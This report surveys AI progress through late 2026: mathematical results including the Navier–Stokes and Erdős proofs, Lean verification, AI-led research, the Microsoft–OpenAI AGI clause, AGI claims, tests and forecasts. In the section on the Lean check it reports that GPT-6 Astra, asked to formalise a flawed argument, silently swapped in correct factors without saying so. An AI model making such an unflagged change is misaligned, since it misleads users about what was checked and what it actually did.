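The 3% does not show that Astra is far below human level, because human mathematicians had solved none of these conjectures when the test began, despite decades of effort on some, and hardly any mathematician would solve one in three days. The test also requires a proof in Lean, which can take much more work than an argument a specialist would accept. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from one known result that the Lean library didn't contain.

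The low score does show that success was still uncommon, which would be hard to tell from company announcements. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI admitted in August to failed attempts on other major problems but did not say how many.

### Problem 126: the primes in a set of sums

One of the two conjectures that Astra solved within the budget involves adding every pair of different numbers in a set of whole numbers and listing the primes that divide the sums. For example, the set {1, 5, 7, 11} has the sums 6, 8, 12, 12, 16 and 18. The only primes that divide any of these are 2 and 3, so a set of four numbers can have only two such primes.

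Keeping the list this short is hard as the set grows. Adding 13 to the set creates the sums 14, 18, 20 and 24, which add the primes 5 and 7 to the list. A different choice of numbers might give a shorter list, and Erdős wanted to know the smallest number of primes that the list can contain for a set of n numbers.

In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of primes must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n. Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n, which is a much stronger result:

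| Numbers in the set (n) | Erdős and Turán: ln n | Astra: √n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 31,623 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so the table compares growth rates and doesn't give minimum numbers of primes. The exact rate is still unknown. The set of whole numbers from 1 to a million has about 149,000 primes in its list, far more than 1,000, and nobody knows how much shorter another set's list could be.

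Astra solved this problem in all four attempts, using three different arguments. It can't have copied a published solution because none existed, though it may have combined published techniques, as human mathematicians do. Another of its five solutions settled a 1962 conjecture about which branching patterns a network must contain once it has enough connections. Adamczewski and Bloom call that proof surprisingly short and elegant, so human mathematicians had missed a fairly simple argument for over 60 years.

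By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI published that month and had generated with a model it did not sell.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up.

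A simpler equation shows how a blow-up can happen. If a speed v starts at 1 and grows at the rate v, it gets very large but stays finite at every moment. If it grows at the rate v² instead, the solution is v = 1/(1 − t), so the speed is 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99, and approaches infinity as t approaches 1. A fluid is much harder to analyse, because its motion can amplify itself in a similar way while its viscosity, or internal friction, smooths it out.

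On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. The solution in the proof is a swirl of fluid that spirals inwards and stretches out as it speeds up. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the proof came from an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". No customer of Microsoft or OpenAI could use that model, so the result is evidence of what neural networks can do, but not of what the products on sale can do.

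About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6.2 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". This is plausible, since the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would cost $5.2 million at Astra's output price.

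People also guided the work. OpenAI's researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, two asking for a proof that the fluid stays smooth and two for a blow-up. When some agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

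OpenAI had started after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of Clay's prize problems. It later traced the rumour to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had kept drafts in Codex, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on them. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release. At first it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Nobody outside the company has been able to check this. Even without the drafts, the rumour was useful because it suggested that these problems were within reach.

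### What the Lean check confirmed

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and found that the two contain different proofs. In one step, the paper claims a bound on a function and its first m derivatives that depends on m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because its bound depends on m + 5 derivatives, and its proof uses a different sum. In another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

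They also show how a false proof can pass such a check. They gave Astra this argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1:

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

The statement is true, but the argument uses the wrong factors. At x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1), which can't be negative in that range. When asked to write the argument in Lean, Astra replaced the wrong factors with the right ones without mentioning the change. The code passed the check, although the written proof was still wrong.

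The Lean code therefore supports OpenAI's theorem, but not every line of the paper. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters most to mathematicians who want to reuse the steps in the paper, since the code doesn't guarantee that those steps are correct.

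The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but say they have learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting.

The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", and that it would take its time with the review. Its rules for awarding the prize require a solution to have been published for at least two years and generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim it.

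OpenAI's proof also relies on an outside force that pushes the fluid. Clay's statement of the problem allows such a force, but using one leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without it. Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed that it can in a 79-page paper published on 20 November. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, they had not yet released a data file that others need to check a key step.

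### The 722 manuscripts and later claims

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, which are strong evidence for those theorems if the Lean statements match the original questions. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Specialists will need a long time to review so many papers, and the total is a poor measure of their quality because important and minor theorems count equally.

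OpenAI has been wrong about such claims before. In October 2025, one of its executives said GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, which was useful but not original research.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI said a model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. That is half of another Clay problem, and the other half, the mass gap, is still open. Five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean code addressed the right question. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

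On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had worked on it with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. On 21 November, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof.

| Claim | Produced by | Checked so far | Missing in late November 2026 |
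|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with an outside force | unreleased OpenAI model | theorem proved in Lean | a readable proof that matches the code; Clay's review |
| Yang–Mills theory has a sound basis | unreleased OpenAI model | Lean proof; five physicists confirmed that it states the right problem | the written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude | Lean specialists certified the statement and the proof | the full written version |
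| Navier–Stokes blow-up without a force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI | no complete outside check | the data file for a key step |

### Choosing a problem and judging the answer

People chose the main problem in each case. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures, Clay listed its problems in 2000, and OpenAI decided which of them to give its agents. Alpöge also chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes him as saying that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps.

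The models did choose many smaller questions, since a 166-page proof needs dozens of intermediate results and nobody gave the agents a list of them. But a model can test an intermediate result by checking whether it helps prove the theorem. No such test exists for whether a new question is worth years of other people's time. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their set measures the ability to solve problems rather than find them, and that finding the right question is the harder part of much of research mathematics.

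Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but it can't determine whether the theorem is interesting or whether its proof contains a new idea that would help elsewhere. Alpöge admitted that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". For now, mathematicians have to find the ideas in these proofs themselves.

A project called First Proof judges AI work more as a journal would. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not published, so every problem is within human reach. In the second round, 30 expert referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing which system had written each one. They considered novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness. Adamczewski and Bloom report that for seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. This is better evidence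 of human-level problem solving than solving an open conjecture would be, because mathematicians have solved the same problems. One limitation is that the mathematicians who solved the problems also chose them.

### AI systems that do AI research

Research on AI is usually harder to check than a proof, because an experiment can run without errors and still address the wrong question or rest on an unfair comparison.

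In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model, the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended in much the same way.

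Two papers are a very small sample, and their authors may prefer their own way of answering a question. But they also know the question best, and they did not complain that the agents couldn't write the code. In Mollick's trial with an academic paper, producing work was also easier for the agent than exercising judgement.

On 6 September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Under this definition, people choose the problems, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. On shorter tasks, of four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed someone to step in. The name is fair, since human interns also need help, but it describes an assistant and not an independent researcher.

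Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Each has good data on its own work but also a commercial reason to look advanced, and outsiders can't repeat either measurement. An outside team could help by rating a random sample of the same tasks without knowing whether Claude or a person had led them.

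Anthropic also looked for a sustained doubling in its pace of progress and did not find one. This is consistent with the 26%, because the rest of the work limits the gain, as it does for software releases. Even if Claude's share took no time, the company would move only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To double its pace this way, it would have to eliminate half the work. The real gain could be smaller, because supervision takes time and experiments still have to wait for computers.

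### When AI research could sustain itself

Better AI can speed up AI research, which can produce still better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., September 2026) examines this feedback. Whether it could sustain itself depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to further research.

A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose that doubling the total research effort improves AI by r doublings, and that each doubling in AI adds s doublings to the research effort. One initial doubling of effort then leads to another s × r doublings, which lead to (s × r)² more, and so on. If s × r is less than 1, the additions shrink and the total is:

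total doublings of effort = 1/(1 − s × r)

If s × r is greater than 1, each round adds more than the last and the process speeds up by itself. The values in the table are invented, except for s in the first two rows, where Anthropic's 26% is a rough stand-in.

| Contribution of AI to research (s) | Return on research (r) | s × r | Total doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| 0.26 | 3.0 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
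| 0.90 | 1.2 | 1.08 | no limit |
| 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 5.0 |

With s at 0.26, r would have to be above 3.8 for progress to sustain itself. The last row shows that even complete automation isn't enough if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. However, Anthropic's own figures suggest that s can change fast, so a company could cross the threshold even if r stays the same.

Both s and r are hard to measure. The 26% may overstate s if Claude mostly leads the easier work, or understate it if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead. To estimate r, a company would have to separate the progress due to better ideas from the progress due to buying more chips. Chips also limit the feedback, because an agent that proposes ten times as many experiments still needs the computing power to run them.

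## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract and the claims that human level has been reached

For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies tried several ways to decide when that had happened, then removed the condition in April 2026. A little over four months later, OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia said AGI was here, without defining it.

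### A licence that stopped at AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, but AGI itself was outside the deal. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this exclusion through the companies' later statements.

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, already defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This works as a statement of purpose but is too loose for a contract. An AI system that outperforms people in 60 out of 100 occupations would meet the definition if work is counted by occupation, but not if it is counted by wages and those 60 earn only 35% of the total. The charter also doesn't specify whether "humans" means typical workers or good ones, or how much supervision a highly autonomous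 system may need. Lawyers could cite GPT-5.5's GDPval score on either side, because the model usually matched or beat the professionals, but people still had to define each task and check the result.

Originally, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. The worry was reasonable, since OpenAI could have used a declaration to end or renegotiate Microsoft's rights.

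In December 2024 the news site The Information, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

Profits are easier to measure than abilities, but they reflect the success of a business rather than the intelligence of its systems. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody took this as a sign of AGI. Conversely, a system that matched people at every mental task might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones. And because the agreement referred to the ability to generate profits, the companies could still have disagreed about how much a system would earn.

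### An expert panel, then fixed dates

In October 2025 the companies signed new terms. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it (Microsoft, 2025). The table compares those terms with those OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | through 2032, including models after AGI | through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
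| Sale of OpenAI's models through its programming interface | only on Azure until AGI, with a few exceptions | on any company's cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a fixed total |

Under the October terms, Microsoft would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Verification would therefore have saved OpenAI money and taken some advantages away from Microsoft, although Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI reduced this conflict of interest.

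A panel is better than letting one side decide, and it can weigh evidence that a formula would miss, such as a model that does well on tests but fails at ordinary work. But it still needs a definition of AGI to judge against. The October announcement gave no definition and named no panel members. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition in the contract was unchanged but again did not publish it, so outsiders could not work out whether any particular model would have met it.

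Under the April agreement, OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause is dead, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. A date works well as a contract term because nobody can dispute whether 2030 has ended. The change is little evidence of how close OpenAI was to AGI, but it suggests that the two companies, despite their legal resources and full access to the models, preferred a contract that didn't require them to decide whether AGI had been reached.

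### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the launch its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and conclude that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He told the newsletter Stratechery, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI itself did not make the claim in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out.

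Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra, after deleting an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial reason to say AGI had arrived. Huang did, and so did Brockman, whose company sells the model. Their financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make them wrong.

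AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both had been more specific earlier in the year. In March Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, just after Fridman had defined it as AI that can start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Jacobs (2026) reports in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Huang pointed out Fridman had not said the company had to last. Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

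Brockman's earlier description of AGI was closer to the usual meaning. He expected it to be uneven in its abilities, but able to do almost any intellectual task that a person does with a computer. He put OpenAI at "70 to 80%" of the way there, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Astra doesn't clearly meet his description. OpenAI reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a process with several steps, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a score that includes credit for unfinished tasks.

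Using a different definition, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and performance as separate, as the Levels of AGI grid does, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The consultancy Forrester also says that AGI is here, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, but the first of its four stages requires only effective work under close supervision in a single field, which leaves out most of what "general" was meant to convey.

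Older definitions were stricter. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus' *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written before Astra, mainly objects that recent claims replace flexible competence in new situations with high scores on known tasks. The objection is fair for many benchmarks, but less so for ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games.

### GPT-6 Astra and the proposed tests of AGI

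A week after the launch, AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The society began by saying that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The table lists the main proposals from the society's survey and the evidence available on each by the end of November.

| Proposed test | What a system has to do | Evidence for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
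| Imitation game | pass as a person in typed conversation | indirect, from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace test | create something that its designers can't explain from its design | indirect, from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | learn unfamiliar games without instructions | almost perfect when it keeps its reasoning between moves |
| METR's time horizon | finish long tasks alone | no published value |
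| Levels of AGI | match skilled adults at most mental tasks | no agreed set of tasks |
| Employment test | do the jobs that people do for pay | succeeds at many tasks, but no evidence for most whole jobs |
| Robot student test | attend university and earn a degree | no known trial |
| Piaget–MacGyver Room | solve problems with whatever objects are in a room | no known trial |
| Coffee test | enter a stranger's home and make coffee | no known trial |
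| Marcus–Brundage tasks | complete at least eight of ten | no ruling by the judges |

ARC-AGI-3 is the only clear success. A test that Astra has not taken does not count as a failure. Some of these tests would need a robot as well as a language model, so the results would depend as much on the robot's hands as on Astra's intelligence.

Whether a machine passes Alan Turing's imitation game depends heavily on the conditions. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, in which people held five-minute typed conversations with another person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction, the figure was 36%. GPT-4.5 could hold a human-sounding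 conversation, but a five-minute chat is little evidence of whether it can learn a job.

On a loose reading of the Lovelace test, almost any large neural network passes, because engineers can seldom explain in detail why a network produced a particular sentence. A strict reading would require an explanation of how training and design led to the result, which nobody can yet give.

AGI Society also lists Astra's results on benchmarks that were not designed to test for AGI, including 57.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects. The exam has no obvious pass mark for human-level intelligence, because no single person knows enough to answer most of the questions, and a system that answered all of them could still be unable to run an office for a week.

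Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that a single test will ever be enough, because intelligence has too many parts (Information Age). That seems right, but even a good set of tests would need a rule for combining the results, and the choice of rule can change the conclusion, as it did for GPT-5's ability scores.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on such a rule in a bet on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which sets out the bet, lists ten tasks and says that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A panel of judges will decide whether AI can do them by the end of 2027. Ten separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed, with a guideline of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

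| Task | Closest evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and describe it accurately | models accept video, but no known trial meets these conditions |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about plot and motives | whole novels fit in the context window; no ruling |
| Write engaging obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts | web search helps, but models still invent facts |
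| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it | ARC-AGI-3, with small games that don't require quick reactions |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | software can check whether a case exists; no ruling |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | large programs, but no evidence of reliable bug-free work |
| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | none |
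| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | none |
| Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | major proofs in mathematics, with human guidance |
| Convert mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | Astra's Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof |

The last task is probably the closest to being passed. An amendment requires 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, limited to results that build on existing libraries of formal proofs. The Navier–Stokes work was on a far larger scale than most papers. But Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code contained a different proof from the one in the paper, and judges would have to decide whether that counts as converting the paper's proof.

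According to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, Marcus wrote on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Three days later he thought Astra might manage one or two (Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*). Marcus is one side in a bet. His estimate seems a little strict for the novel and the proofs, but nobody has published the trials needed to correct it.

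Marcus was more impressed by Astra than this count suggests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it a genuine advance and felt vindicated because the model wrote out symbolic descriptions of the games it was playing, something he had long said AI would need. His main question was how reliably it could do this outside a test.

The bet demands much more than typical human ability. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the ten tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. A system can fail only two tasks, so it must succeed at at least two of those last four, which hardly any person could do. One reader commented at the time that books and discoveries of this quality were closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Failing the bet therefore doesn't show that a system is below human level.

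At odds of 10 to 1, Brundage would pay $20,000 if he lost and Marcus would pay $2,000 if he lost, so Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average (20,000/22,000). In January 2025, forecasters gave him a 17% chance, according to a copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. That forecast is too old to use as a current estimate.

### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

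In November 2026, Ethan Mollick judged a newer model more cautiously than Brockman had judged an earlier one. His definition in One Useful Thing is AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He deliberately excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs, where computer work is only one part.

By that definition he called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He thought the gaps were now harder to describe and often involved taste and judgement, as in his trials with a literature course and a research paper. He no longer saw simple mistakes or invented facts as the main gaps.

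Mollick's definition covers nearly the same tasks as Brockman's earlier one, so the difference between "almost" and "there" is mainly about how many gaps a system can have and still qualify. Mollick's answer seems better supported, because he describes particular failures and the kinds of work they affect.

The label "jagged AGI" is less useful than his description. It is close to a contradiction for someone who thinks "general" means having no large gaps. Burnell and colleagues, for example, would look for performance above the human median on all ten of their abilities. A customer would learn more from hearing that Fable can build a working website but may not notice that the site is dull.

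### Forecasts and their definitions

Demis Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide. In December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he suggested about 2030 or slightly earlier. He also admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the subject seriously.

The table compares his estimate with three sets of forecasts. The years for the groups are medians, or the years their combined forecasts reach 50%.

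| Forecast | What has to exist | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, 2026 | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | one system that passes a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | one system that passes a two-hour conversation test, does well on exams and programming problems, and can assemble a model car | 2032 |
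| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | the same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, researchers, 2023 | machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, researchers, 2023 | machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |

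The Metaculus dates come from the public forecasting site's list of AGI questions on 26 July. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

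The definition of AGI affects the forecasts on Metaculus, where the harder version is forecast to arrive four years after the easier one. The easier version also has a condition that is awkward to settle. It allows fewer than ten copies of the school exam in the training data, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more, so a system could have all the required abilities and still fail.

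The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is demanding because of the word "every". If a system had a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each of 100 occupations, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of meeting it in all of them (0.99^100). Real abilities are not independent, but failing to meet the standard in one occupation is still enough to delay AGI under this definition. The institute's two groups gave answers to the same question that were only three years apart.

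Its median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. The two figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the chance would reach 50% only after 2050. News reports that leave out the condition make the experts sound more confident than they were.

The AI Impacts survey shows most clearly how much wording can affect forecasts. Researchers randomly assigned to the question about tasks gave a date 69 years earlier than those asked about occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too, and most of the gap cannot be a real difference between two kinds of AI. People seem to picture a longer process when they think about whole jobs. The survey is also old for this field, since it came before the first reasoning models, and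 the forecast date for machines doing every task had already moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year.

Hassabis's definition is also demanding and includes abilities that he says current systems lack, yet his date is about 20 years earlier than that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Definitions alone don't explain that gap, so he must also expect faster progress than they do. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That supports a date before 2050, but it doesn't establish that continual learning and reliability will improve by 2028.
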